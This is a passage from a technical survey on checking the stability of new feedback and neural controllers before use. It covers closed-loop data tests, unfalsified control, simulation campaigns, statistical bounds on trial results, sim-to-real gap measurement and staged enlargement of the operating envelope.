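which is 1.7 radians per second for k = 4 and 18 for k = 20. Between gains of 1 and 3 the condition already holds at zero frequency, so the small-gain form is the special case that needs no phase measurement. Lanzon and colleagues stress this link between the size of the controller change and the experimental effort, because methods that first identify the full loop need the same effort however small the change is.

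A simpler test can reject some controllers immediately. Engineers apply a constant probe and wait for z to settle. If it settles at zero or with the opposite sign to the probe, the new controller fails. Settling with the same sign is only weak evidence that the new loop is stable. Suppose the real plant has a delay of 0.1 seconds that nobody has noticed. The incumbent tolerates a delay of 0.60 seconds, but the new controller, with gain k = 20, tolerates only 0.076. With k = 20, z settles at 19 times the probe, so the controller passes this test. But by 19.8 radians per second, the phase of T has fallen by 284 degrees. The nearest whole turn is 360 degrees, so the new loop would oscillate with growing amplitude. Engineers can detect this with the phase test without a model of the delay.

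### Noise and the published examples

Disturbances that die out don't affect the settled value of z. The phase measurement can also be rough, because engineers only need to round it to the nearest whole turn. At ω₀ the true phase is within 90 degrees of its final value, which leaves at least another 90 degrees for measurement error. The test is more sensitive to error where T is close to zero. With a 10 percent error in H, the phase-based form is inconclusive for gains between 1 and 1.09, but it still has no upper limit on gain.

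Dehghani, Anderson and Kennedy, in *Practical Novel Tests for Ensuring Safe Adaptive Control*, simulated a plant with a gain of 1.2 and a library of controllers designed for 441 different models. The incumbent had a bandwidth of 2 radians per second. The first candidate aimed for a slightly higher bandwidth of 2.1, but its design model had only half the plant's true gain. It failed the constant-probe test because z settled at −0.07, though a measurement offset of 0.07 could have hidden the negative sign. Its loop would have had a mode growing at 0.0136 per second. Such a mode takes over a minute to grow by a factor of 2.7, so a short trial on the machine could have missed it. A second candidate, designed from a more accurate model, passed both tests, with a phase of −37 degrees at a cut-off of 0.69 radians per second.

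For plants with several inputs, T is a matrix and the tests use its determinant. Lanzon and colleagues rejected a controller for a two-input plant after two constant-probe experiments gave a determinant of −0.77. With that controller, the loop would have had three growing modes. In the 2008 paper, Dehghani and colleagues validated a controller for a five-state model of a distillation column from measurements up to 1.84 radians per second.

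*Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data* (Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues, 2009) estimates that errors of about 3 dB in magnitude and 30 degrees in phase would not have changed the test result in its single-input example. The published examples are all simulations, so they provide little evidence of how well the tests work with friction, sensor drift or a plant that changes during the experiment.

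### A loop that tracks well and still diverges

A controller can follow its reference accurately in a loop that is unstable. Take the plant 1/(s − 1), which is the running example, with the controller 2(s − 1)/(s + 1) acting on the difference between the reference and x. The factor s − 1 cancels, and the response from reference to x is

2/(s + 3)

This is faster than the incumbent's response and shows no sign of trouble. But the response of x to a disturbance at the plant's input is

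(s + 1)/((s − 1)(s + 3))

which diverges. If the actuator has no limit, a constant disturbance of 0.001 produces a deviation of about 11 after ten seconds.

Internal stability rules this out because it requires all four responses, from the reference and the input disturbance to the plant's input and output, to be stable. The tests of Lanzon and colleagues check internal stability, so they reject this controller. Here T = (s + 3)(s − 1)/(s + 1)², and a constant probe makes z settle at −3 times the probe.

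The controller is a small recurrent one. With e for the tracking error and h for its memory, it computes

dh/dt = −h + e, u = 2e − 4h

Combining this with the plant's equation shows that x − 2h grows by a factor of 2.7 every second, regardless of the reference. If both x and h start at zero, x − 2h stays at zero, so tests that start from rest and vary only the reference will miss this growth. Engineers can expose it by injecting small disturbances at the plant's input and at the sensor.

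Even the four responses may not be enough for a recurrent controller. Suppose its memory contains another number m that obeys dm/dt = m + x, and the output layer does not use m. All four responses are stable, but m diverges until it overflows the computer's number format. In a neural network, a unit with no visible effect on the output at small values may also begin to affect it at large ones. Engineers can read the controller's memory, unlike hidden states in the plant, so they can log it and check that it stays bounded in long runs with disturbances.

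A memory that is stable in the loop can also drift while the controller is disconnected. For example, an integrator fed a small constant error drifts until it is connected. This complicates the earlier advice to let a network process live measurements before it takes over. Cheong (2012), in *Assessment of prospective controllers*, gives each disconnected controller a subcontroller that keeps the controller's memory bounded until it is connected.

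### Unfalsified control

Unfalsified control judges many candidates at once and assumes almost nothing about the plant. In the version that Cheong describes, a program records u and x and computes for each candidate the reference that would have produced them. This fictitious reference is the same signal as z. The candidate's cost is the largest value so far of

size of (u, x) / (size of z + ρ)

where size means the square root of the accumulated squares and ρ is a small positive constant. When another candidate's cost is lower than the current controller's by more than a set amount, the program switches to it. Cheong's theorem covers sets with at least one feasible candidate, meaning one whose cost stays below a fixed limit for every possible recording from the plant. The number of switches is then finite, and the cost of the last controller stays bounded.

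The guarantee applies to the final controller, and the cost can be a poor guide before that controller is reached. Suppose the incumbent runs the example plant with a constant probe, and ρ is negligible. For k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, the cost of u = −kx tends to √2/|k − 1| ≈ 2.83 as the recording gets longer, yet one of these controllers destabilises the plant. The cost doesn't distinguish them because it depends only on size, not sign. The phase-based test does, because T starts at −0.5 for k = 0.5 and at 0.5 for k = 1.5.

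No control (k = 0) has a cost of about 1.6. If the candidates were k = 1.5 and k = 0, the program would switch control off. With a probe of 0.1, x would then pass 1 after 1.7 seconds, and an actuator limited to inputs between −1 and 1 could no longer bring it back. After a one-minute recording, the cost of k = 0 would take about 2.6 seconds to exceed that of k = 1.5, because the accumulated sizes still include the calm minute. This doesn't contradict Cheong's theorem, because no gain is feasible with a limited actuator. Some recordings begin with x already beyond the point of recovery.

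In *Verifying stabilizing controllers via closed-loop noisy data*, Dehghani, Anderson and colleagues describe an example in which unfalsified control connected a destabilising controller. The plant's input reached 1.228 million, although the reference was a sine wave of size 1. They add that no general bound exists on how long such a controller stays connected.

Persistent disturbances such as wind or sensor noise move the loop even without a reference signal, so the cost of a good controller can grow without limit. For random noise, Cheong replaces ρ with a term that grows as the square root of time, which makes any stabilising controller feasible with probability 1. The guarantee is weaker, however, because Cheong notes that an unstable loop can meet the new condition if the term grows faster than the real disturbance.

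### What a finite recording leaves open

The signals in a diverging loop are finite at any finite time, so its cost is finite too. As Cheong points out, a finite recording in unfalsified control therefore never falsifies stability. It can only show that a controller has exceeded a chosen performance limit. The tests based on T can give a result on stability because they require more assumptions, including a linear plant.

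A further assumption concerns how T behaves between the measured frequencies. In the running example with k = 4, T changes by at most 2 for each radian per second, because the old loop's response to a pulse decays at a known rate. The magnitude of T is never below 1, so measurements every 0.5 radians per second are close enough to rule out T passing through zero between them, even if each measured value is wrong by almost 0.25. Cheong uses bounds on the loop's pulse response and on the disturbance to determine when such predictions are reliable for plants with several inputs and outputs.

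Frequencies above ω₀ also matter. Suppose the machine has a resonance at 50 radians per second that makes its response five times as large as the simple model predicts. For k = 4, the resonance raises |T − 1| only to about 0.2, which is harmless. For k = 20, it raises |T − 1| to 1.8, so the measurement must extend beyond 18 radians per second. Engineers who know little about the machine's high-frequency behaviour have good reason to propose small changes and repeat the experiment after each one.

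Noisy data force a trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections. *Data-driven controller validation* (2009) proposes a test that needs no plant model and guarantees stability if the recording is infinitely long. With finite noisy data, the test can only estimate the stability condition, and allowing for the error makes it conservative. Users set two variables to control how conservative it is. *On Validating Closed-Loop Behaviour from Noisy Frequency-Response Measurements* instead uses a plant model and bounds, at each frequency, the distance used to define the nu-gap.

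### Plants whose parameters vary

The phase of T means little if the plant changes during the measurement, as an aircraft does when its speed changes. *Safe LPV Controller Switching* (Trangbaek, 2011) extends the method to linear plants whose equations depend on a parameter that varies over time but can be measured. T must still have a stable inverse. To test this, engineers fit a parameter-dependent model T̂ to the recorded r and z, then search for a Lyapunov function for the inverse of T̂.

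Trangbaek uses a small-gain condition to allow for the modelling error Δ. If T = T̂ + Δ and the inverse of T̂ is stable, the new controller is safe when the gain of T̂⁻¹Δ is below 1. In the running example with k = 1.2, the inverse has a gain of up to 5, so any error with a gain below 0.2 is tolerable. With k = 4, the error's gain only has to be below 1. The data must therefore be more accurate when the controller is closer to failing.

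Trangbaek simulated an unstable three-state plant 50 times with different noise and tested four candidates that had 85, 70, 55 and 40 percent of the incumbent's state-feedback gain. Only the first two stabilised the plant. The table shows how often each test accepted a candidate. The first number is for 800 samples and a simple fitting method, and the second is for 2,000 samples and a more elaborate one.

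| Candidate's gain relative to the incumbent | Stabilises the plant | Accepted using a plant model | Accepted using T with an error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | yes | 50, 46 | 50, 50 |
| 70% | yes | 45, 45 | 49, 49 |
| 55% | no | 35, 40 | 10, 4 |
| 40% | no | 28, 34 | 0, 0 |

Without the error allowance, the test based on T accepted all four candidates every time, so most of its reliability came from the allowance. With the allowance, it still accepted a destabilising controller in 10 of 50 runs, and in 4 of 50 with the better data. Trangbaek estimated the gain of Δ with a Fourier transform, which isn't strictly valid for a varying plant, and describes estimating such errors from data as an open problem. A false acceptance rate of 8 percent seems far too high for a test meant to replace caution on a real machine, though the test might be good enough to screen out poor candidates.

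### What carries over to a neural policy

A neural policy breaks the assumption that the controller is linear, but the small-gain form survives if engineers can bound how much the policy differs from the incumbent. Write the policy as

u = −2x + n(x)

The difference between the new and old controllers' outputs, n(x), enters the old loop at the same point as the probe did. If a probe of size at most 1 can move x by at most g, and |n(x)| is at most γ|x|, the new loop is stable when γg < 1.

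For the new policy u = −tanh(2x), engineers can compute the ratio |n(x)|/|x| from the weights alone. The ratio is zero at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at |x| = 0.957. In the running example g is 1, so the test certifies |x| < 0.957, which happens to be the whole region of attraction. If g may be 10 percent larger than measured, the certified region shrinks to |x| < 0.86. The test uses no model of the plant, but it assumes that the plant stays linear over this range and that the old loop returns from its starting state without overshooting. The second assumption is true here but often false for plants with more states.

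For a recurrent policy, the difference also depends on past measurements. The earlier controller that acts on a running average with averaging time θ is a simple example. Near the equilibrium, the largest product of the two gains at any frequency is 2θ/(1 + θ), which is below 1 exactly when θ is below 1 second, the true limit. A large recurrent network needs a proven bound on the gain of the whole difference, which integral quadratic constraints can sometimes supply, and an allowance for the memory's contents at the moment of switching. Zenati and colleagues bound a similar difference from a reference loop, but they start from a plant model.

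The phase-based form is valid only very close to the equilibrium. For example, the controller u = −tanh(20x) would pass on the nominal plant, but the test wouldn't show how far from the equilibrium that result holds. A ReLU policy may have no single slope at the equilibrium, and then the linear test doesn't apply.

Stability is harder to predict for nonlinear plants. *Nonlinear analysis for verifying closed-loop stability before inserting a new controller* (Cha, Dehghani and Anderson, 2009) extends the theory to them using kernel representations, which describe a system by an equation that its input and output satisfy jointly. A companion paper by the same authors, *Verifying nonlinear controllers for stability utilizing closed-loop noisy data*, develops a test that uses recorded data when the plant and both controllers are nonlinear.

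Any test that relies on a measured gain must account for the size of the probe. Suppose the real plant is dx/dt = x + x³ + u. Under the incumbent controller, a constant probe of 0.1 moves x to 0.101, so the gain from probe to x is 1.01. A probe of 0.3 gives a gain of 1.13, and a constant probe above 0.385 makes even the incumbent's loop diverge. Newer small-gain theorems suit this plant well because they cover loops that are stable only while the energy of outside signals stays below a threshold. But they require an upper bound on the gain over the whole permitted range, and an experiment measures the gain only for the signals that engineers tried.

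## Simulation campaigns and repeated trials

A recording made under the old controller contains only the signals that engineers considered safe to apply to the machine. In simulation, they can connect the new controller and test it under much harsher conditions, because a simulated crash damages nothing. A simulator can include actuator lag, sensor noise and computer timing, which many proofs leave out. It can also run a network with several hundred memory states, far too many to search exhaustively. But each run checks only one combination of starting state, plant and disturbance, so even many runs can't cover a whole region the way a proof does.

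### Building a campaign

A campaign often begins with a sweep, in which engineers vary the plant's parameters over a grid. In the running example with u = −sat(2x), a run that starts at x = 0.7 recovers if b/a is above 0.7. A sweep over five values each of a and b, from 0.8 to 1.2, has 25 runs, and only the one with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8 diverges.

The same grid with ten uncertain parameters would need almost ten million runs, so engineers instead use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing parameter values at random. If a and b are uniformly distributed over their ranges, the loop diverges in 0.7 percent of runs. All the failures lie in a small triangle at one corner of the uncertainty set, and about two-thirds of campaigns with 59 random runs would miss it.

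A worst-case search uses each result to choose the next run. Here the program could score each run by the value of x after one second. That value rises with a and falls with b, so a search that keeps increasing the score ends at the dangerous corner. In a larger system, the search may stop at a plant that is only locally the worst, so failing to find a divergence is weaker evidence than a proof. Many randomised simulations of the F/A-18, for example, missed the falling leaf.

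Run length also matters because, even at the worst corner, x only drifts from 0.70 to 0.78 in the first second, which could be mistaken for a slow recovery.

Random disturbances can make a loop look better than it is. Suppose u = −2x controls the nominal plant, and an error between −0.1 and 0.1 is added to the right-hand side of the equation. If the error is drawn uniformly from this range every 0.1 seconds, the typical deviation of x is 0.013. If the error stays at 0.1, x settles at 0.1. A campaign therefore needs steady and slowly varying disturbances as well as noise.

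Engineers then replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer runs the controller while a simulator calculates the plant's response in real time. The controller u = −20x tolerates a delay of up to 0.076 seconds on the nominal plant. A computer that reads the sensor every 0.05 seconds, applies its answer one cycle later and holds it for a full cycle has an average delay of 0.075 seconds. The exact calculation shows an oscillation that grows by a factor of about 1.3 every second, even though the average delay is below the limit. Connecting the real actuators adds their friction, lag and speed limits, but the simulated part of the loop can still be wrong.

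### Measuring a margin on a nonlinear loop

To measure a margin in simulation, engineers insert an extra gain or delay into the loop and increase the change until the loop fails. For a linear loop, this reproduces the classical margins. For a nonlinear loop, the result also depends on how strongly they disturb the loop.

In the running example with u = −sat(2x) and a = b = 1, suppose a sudden push moves x away from zero. The gain column below covers the case where the actuator delivers only a fraction of its normal force. The delay column covers the case where the actuator works normally but the controller acts on old measurements.

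| Size of the push | Actuator gain may fall to | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 s |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.22 s |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 s |

With the small push, the margins match those from linear analysis. After a push of 0.8, a weakened actuator can return x to zero only if its full force still exceeds 0.8. If the controller's response is delayed, x keeps growing, and after 0.22 seconds it passes 1, beyond which the controller cannot bring it back. The margin therefore means little unless engineers also report the size of the disturbance.

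The gain's location in the loop also matters. If the fault scales down the sensor reading instead of the actuator's force, the loop still recovers from a push of 0.8 as long as the gain is above 0.50, because full force remains available. Near the equilibrium, the two faults have the same effect.

### What a series of successes proves

Suppose that a controller fails in a fraction p of trials. The probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate when no trial fails:

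p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 5 percent for 59 trials and 1 percent for 299, and showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials. Engineers can still calculate a bound after a failure, but it is weaker. With one failure, they need 93 trials rather than 59 to show a rate below 5 percent.

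The bound applies only to the distribution that engineers sampled. In the earlier example, 0.7 percent of random plants diverged when started from x = 0.7. If wear keeps b between 0.8 and 0.9 on the real machines, the rate rises to 2.9 percent. As with interval predictor models, successive moments of one run are not independent trials.

Engineers have to finalize the controller before they sample the trials. Suppose they test ten candidates, each with a true failure rate just over 1 percent. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 trials by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. They could guard against this by running 528 trials per candidate, or by testing the chosen one again on fresh trials. Repeating the old trials after retuning doesn't help, because the retuned controller may be tuned to those particular cases.

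### A neural controller at 64 cruise conditions

In *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft*, Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2026) ran a parameter sweep on a simulated Cessna Citation X. Their controller regulates the pitch rate, the speed at which the aircraft's nose rises or falls. It combines a conventional fixed-gain controller with an estimator, which updates a local model of the aircraft during the run, and a neural network, which adjusts its weights to cancel the remaining error.

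The 64 flight conditions cover altitudes from 1,500 to 12,200 metres and calibrated airspeeds from 314 to 611 kilometres per hour. The simulation reproduces the flight dynamics of a research simulator that its manufacturer, CAE, validated against flight-test data. The controller was supposed to make the aircraft respond like a chosen reference model.

| Property of the response | Reference model | Range over the 64 conditions |
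|---|---|---|
| Damping ratio | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Natural frequency | 4 rad/s | 4.31 to 5.27 rad/s |
| Settling time | 1.22 s | 1 to 1.85 s |
| Overshoot | 21% | 6 to 28% |

According to Andrianantara and colleagues, all 64 responses met Level 1, the best grade in the US military standard for flying qualities. Every response falls outside the frequency range in their requirements table, 0.3 to 2 radians per second, but this appears to be the standard's damping range mislabeled as frequency.

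The simulations also included a tailwind gust of 40 metres per second, moderate turbulence, actuator noise and an elevator that had lost half its effectiveness. The controller reportedly remained stable and kept its Level 1 rating in all of these tests. The gust and turbulence tests also affected the tuning. Raising the network's gain and learning rate improved tracking in calm air, but too much of either could make the loop diverge in disturbed air. Engineers who tuned only in calm air might have chosen an unsafe setting.

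The 64 successes don't support the 5 percent bound on the failure rate, because the team chose the conditions rather than sampling them at random, and used the same conditions for tuning. Every run had the same mass, 15,000 kilograms, and the same centre of gravity. The disturbance tests show that the loop withstands particular faults, but not how much worse each fault could get before the loop fails.

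The network's weights start at zero and change during flight, so the controller's behaviour depends on how it has already adapted. A short run from zero therefore doesn't show how it would handle a gust after hours of adaptation. The paper's Lyapunov argument relies on the estimator's errors shrinking towards zero, which leaves the simulations as the main evidence, and no pilot took part in them.

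### Perturbing a trained policy

*MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy by reinforcement learning and adds a network that learns a Lyapunov function from sequences of states. The training rewards actions that make this function fall quickly. Without the Lyapunov network, the method is close to SAC, a standard algorithm, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the network contributes.

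The researchers trained each method five times on each of six simulated tasks, kept the policy with the highest score, and ran it from 100 fixed starting states. The table shows how many of the 100 runs came within 0.01 of the target.

| Task | MSACL | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 98 | 74 |
| Ducted fan | 100 | 95 |
| Two-link robot arm | 100 | 67 |
| Car following a path | 99 | 85 |
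| Quadrotor following a path | 100 | 0 |

If the starting states are a fresh random sample, 100 successes in 100 trials imply a failure rate below 3 percent, and the pendulum's two failures imply a rate below about 6 percent. These bounds apply to the selected policies, so another training run could do much worse. The results also depend on the length of the training sequences. On the robot arm, MSACL reached the target from 64 of the 100 starting states when trained on 10-step sequences and from all 100 when trained on 20-step sequences. On the ducted fan, the longer sequences reduced the number of successes from 100 to 95. The main comparison appears to use the better length for each of these tasks, which favors MSACL somewhat.

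The quadrotor took about 50 steps on average to come within 0.01 of its path. It stayed within 0.05 for the remaining 950 steps, but within 0.01 for only about 620 of them.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the simulated machines without retraining the policies. They set the pendulum's length to 0.5 and 1.0 and the ducted fan's mass to 5 and 12, and added random noise to the motion. All the plotted paths still converged to near the equilibrium. A car policy trained on straight lines followed a circle and a sine wave with a position error below 0.1. These results are encouraging evidence of robustness, but Zhang and colleagues report no failure rates for the perturbation tests, and none of those tests adds a delay. They say that performance degrades under extreme disturbances and that the method gives no formal guarantee of stability.

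### Lyapunov functions fitted to recordings

The Lyapunov network in MSACL is trained on samples, and nobody has checked it between them. Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, fits such a function directly to a robot's recorded motion, without a plant model or access to the controller. The function has the form

V = ξᵀQξ

where ξ contains the tracking error and its rate of change. A neural network computes the matrix Q in a way that always makes it positive definite. Training penalises recorded moments at which V fails to decrease at a chosen rate, but the method tolerates some violations because real data are noisy. Shen describes this as certifying stability, though the short paper reports no numerical results.

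The fit can be good even when the loop is unstable. Shen's network computes Q from the tracking error, so Q can differ from state to state. Suppose the recording follows dx/dt = x as x grows from 0.1 to 1. In one dimension Q is a single number and V = Qx², so if Q equals 1/x³ over this range, V is 1/x. This V is positive and decreases throughout the recording, although the system is diverging. A Lyapunov proof would fail because V must be zero at x = 0, so it would have to increase somewhere between there and x = 0.1.

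Shen's stated stability condition is even weaker, because it requires only that the rate of change of V stay below a positive constant, which allows V to keep growing. For the same diverging recording, V = 0.01x² never grows faster than 0.02, so it meets the condition for any constant above 0.02.

Samples can support a proof if engineers also know how fast the tested quantity can change between them. In the earlier exhaustive search, V = x² decreased wherever F = sat(2x) − x was positive. F is at least 0.1 at each of the nine points 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. It changes by at most 1 per unit of x, and every state between these points is within 0.05 of one of them, so F is at least 0.05 between them. The nine samples and the limit on the rate of change therefore prove that F is positive from 0.1 to 0.9. Engineers need to establish that limit separately, because a steep drop between two sampled points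 would not appear in the data.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and machine

These simulated results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Engineers can measure its error by giving the simulator and the real machine the same starting state and input, then comparing where each ends up. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, turned this comparison into a statistical bound on the error.

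The tests used small wheeled robots on the Robotarium, a platform at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. The model treated both as a point with a position and a heading. For each sample, the robot went to a random position and received a random command, and the difference between its next state and the model's prediction was recorded. The largest difference served as the bound on the gap between the model and the robot. By the same formula as for trials without failure, 600 samples show with 95 percent confidence that the bound covers at least 99.5 percent of new samples from the same distribution. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave 97 percent coverage.

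They then added a random error of up to this size to every step of the model and searched for controllers that succeeded in simulation. With 300 runs, they could claim a success rate of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which weakens this claim, but a further check with 20,000 simulated runs supported it. On the real machines, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded. Taken alone, these hardware runs only show that the failure rate is below 7 percent for the wheeled robots and below 26 percent for the four-legged robot.

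The gap bound applies to a single step, but a run could last 200 steps. On average, one step in such a run could exceed the bound at 99.5 percent coverage, and six could at 97 percent. The simulations also drew each step's error independently, so they would understate the effect of a steady error, such as a wheel that always pulls to the left. The method assumes that samples are independent and that engineers can measure the real state. The hardest assumption to guarantee is that the new controller will meet roughly the same mix of states and commands as the experiment did.

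A single bound on the gap between a model and a simulator must be large enough for the worst state, which can make the design too cautious elsewhere. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the bound vary with the state and input. They compared a simple model of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a more detailed simulator that includes random effects. A controller designed with their earlier method, which treated the simulator as deterministic, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. With the new gap function, there were no collisions in 1,000 runs.

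To get the bound, Sangeerth and colleagues repeated each simulated step 1,000 times and averaged the results. They assumed limits on the variance and on how fast the responses change between sampled states, but estimated both from data. Their guarantee, stated as 95.95 percent, covers only the average path. An average can be misleading near an unstable equilibrium, where it may stay at zero even if half the runs diverge upwards and half downwards.

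The published bound is also too large, since it allows a position error of about 0.11 metres in a 0.01-second step, during which the robot can drive at most 0.01 metres. No controller could steer around obstacles if errors that large kept pushing the robot in the worst direction, so it is hard to see how the guarantee follows. The 1,000 runs without a collision are stronger evidence, and they put the failure rate below 0.3 percent for that starting point in that simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues leave real-world measurements to future work.

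Engineers can also correct the simulator's success rate without modelling its errors step by step. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots that handle objects. It uses a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which combines many simulated trials with a small number of paired trials, each run both on the robot and in simulation.

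Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 50 scenes run both ways, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times on the robot, with different results in only five scenes. The average difference is 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the robot's success rate is 80 percent. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 8 points either way, compared with 11 points for the 50 real trials alone. The improvement depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. If real and simulated successes were unrelated, this simple correction would widen the interval to about 14 points. The paired scenes also have to represent the robot's working conditions, and engineers have to recreate each one in the simulator, which they can do only approximately.

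## Enlarging the operating envelope in stages

Proofs, recordings and simulations cover only the plants, states and signals included in them, and the evidence is usually strongest near the equilibrium. Engineers can therefore approve a small envelope, run the machine inside it, and use the new data to decide whether a larger one is safe.

### The staged procedure

Before the first run, engineers need an uncertainty set based on prior knowledge and a fallback controller they trust, often the incumbent. They also need a certified region for the fallback that covers every plant in the set. They write down the stage gates, the conditions for enlarging the envelope, before they see any data. Then they repeat six steps:

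1. Run the machine inside the current envelope, with a monitor that hands control to the fallback if the state gets too close to the edge.
2. Add a probing signal and record the response, including near the edge.
3. Fit the plant model again and compute the new uncertainty set.
4. Recompute the stability margins and the certified region for every plant in that set.
5. Compare the worst values with the stage gate. If the controller is new, also test it on the recorded data before connecting it.
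6. If everything passes, enlarge the envelope by no more than the permitted step. If anything fails, keep the old envelope and controller, and improve the data, the model or the design.

For the running example with u = −sat(2x), suppose we know beforehand that a is between 0.7 and 1.3 and b is between 0.8 and 1.2. Experiments inside the first envelope then narrow both ranges to 0.95–1.05. The table gives the worst value over each uncertainty set.

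| | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Certified region | \|x\| < 0.615 | \|x\| < 0.905 |
| Gain may fall to | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Phase margin | 36° | 56° |
| Delay margin | 0.49 s | 0.58 s |

The certified region grows by almost half, although the controller is the same in both columns. In the first column, the plant with b = 0.8 has the smallest phase margin and the plant with b = 1.2 has the smallest delay margin, so checking a single "worst plant" isn't enough.

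### Raising the bandwidth: the windsurfer approach

Control engineers first worked out this alternation for bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which a loop follows commands. Kosut (2001), in *Iterative Adaptive Control*, traces the idea to conversations with Brian Anderson about learning to windsurf. A beginner starts with gentle corrections, learns how the board responds, and then tightens control. Lee, Anderson and colleagues, in *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, turned this into a method that starts with a rough model and a robust controller and gradually raises the bandwidth. Anderson (2002), in *Windsurfing Approach to Iterative Control Design*, calls each increase "comparatively modest".

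Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *An H∞ algorithm for the windsurfer approach to adaptive robust control*, give an explicit rule for increasing the bandwidth in steps. The initial bandwidth is at most a tenth of the plant's lowest resonant frequency. At each step, the new controller has to meet the design targets on the model, and the real closed loop has to respond much as the model predicts. If both conditions hold, engineers raise the bandwidth by 10 percent. Otherwise, they return to the previous controller and identify the plant again with that controller running.

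For a plant with one input and one output, the mismatch in the second test is the largest value over frequency of

(|C| + 1/|C|) × |T_real − T_model|

where C is the controller's response and T is the closed loop's response from reference to output. The factor in front is never below 2. It grows when the controller's gain is very high or very low, which is when a good match in tracking can hide a poor match elsewhere in the loop.

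The test case was a simulated robot arm with resonances near 3, 12 and 31 radians per second. The bandwidth began at 0.1 radians per second.

| Model | Highest bandwidth accepted | Why the increases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 rad/s | At 1.0, the mismatch reached 0.470, above its starting value of 0.468 |
| Second | just under 8.2 rad/s | At 8.2, the controller missed the design target and the mismatch was 0.568 |
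| Third | 11.2 rad/s | No faster controller met the design target |

For the second experiment, Dehghani and colleagues added sine waves at the three resonant frequencies, which they knew roughly from the first model. The final mismatch was 0.257. An older version of the method had reached 12 radians per second, but with a mismatch of 2.15, so its controller behaved quite differently on the arm than on the model. Going from 0.1 to 11.2 in 10 percent increments takes about 50 steps.

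The step rule doesn't guarantee that the next controller is stable. Engineers can measure the mismatch only once the new controller is running, and the formula assumes both loops are stable. The rule relies on small changes having small effects. In the running example, a small step is very safe. Increasing the decay rate of deviations from 1 to 1.1 raises the gain from 2 to 2.1, and the small-gain test on recorded data permits any gain up to 3. Near a sharp resonance, a 10 percent step could use up much more of the allowed increase in gain. The tests Lanzon and colleagues published two years later address this gap because they need data only from the old controller.

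Kosut also points out that, even with unlimited data, an iterative scheme may not settle on the best controller. Each fit minimises the model's error under the current controller and ignores how the data would change under a different one. So when the windsurfer algorithm stops, a faster controller may still be possible for that plant.

Steps can also be too small. *A Learn-to-Fly Approach for Adaptively Tuning Flight Control Systems* describes tuning two feedback gains on a simulated NASA research aircraft with a 1.9-metre wingspan. The program changed one gain at a time by 10 percent, identified the closed loop after each manoeuvre, and used the differences to choose the next gains. The changes had to be small enough to give an accurate local slope but large enough to stand out from the noise. Grauer, the paper's author, preferred to lower the gains rather than raise them, to guard against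 large responses.

Five manoeuvres, with 65 seconds of data, brought the estimated damping ratio to 0.690 against a target of 0.70. This is within the 2 percent tolerance (0.686 to 0.714), but the estimate's uncertainty was 0.038, which is larger than the tolerance. That is acceptable for tuning, but a stage gate that protects the machine should use the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range instead of the estimate.

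### Enlarging the set of states: safe exploration

Raising the bandwidth doesn't enlarge the region of attraction when the actuator's limit sets the boundary, as it does in the running example.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) enlarges the region of states directly. The method starts with an approximate plant model and a controller that is stable in a small region. It learns the plant model's error from measurements using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every state and input. At each point on a grid of states, the program calculates an upper confidence limit on the value of the Lyapunov function V one step later. This limit must be below the current value of V by more than a set margin. The margin allows for the gaps between grid points and depends on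 how fast the plant, the controller and V can change.

The largest set V ≤ c that passes this check becomes the new envelope. Inside it, the program searches for state-input pairs whose next state stays in the set even in the worst case within the confidence limits. It measures the most uncertain of these pairs, then updates the model and the policy. If exploration reaches the boundary, the current policy takes over as the fallback.

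The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ for all stages together, where the user picks δ, every estimated region lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the method also explores at least as far as an idealised learner that already knows the next value of V to within a chosen error at every safe point. The proof assumes that the plant has no random disturbances, that the sensors measure the full state with bounded or similarly well-behaved noise, and that a known bound limits how irregular the model's error can be.

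The experiment used a simulated pendulum and started from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated region for a neural policy with two layers of 32 ReLU units had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. But Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical confidence limits too conservative for efficient learning and replaced them with two standard deviations. The confidence then applies to each state separately instead of to the whole region. The practical version also gives up the guarantee about how far it explores.

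They note that a fixed grid requires too much computation as the number of states grows, and suggest an adaptive one. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN now do something similar. But the published pendulum proofs that use alpha-beta-CROWN rely on fixed limits on the torque error, so engineers would first have to convert the statistical limits into fixed ones.

### A cubic term that the first envelope hides

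The table for the running example assumed that the plant really is dx/dt = ax + bu. Suppose instead that the true plant is

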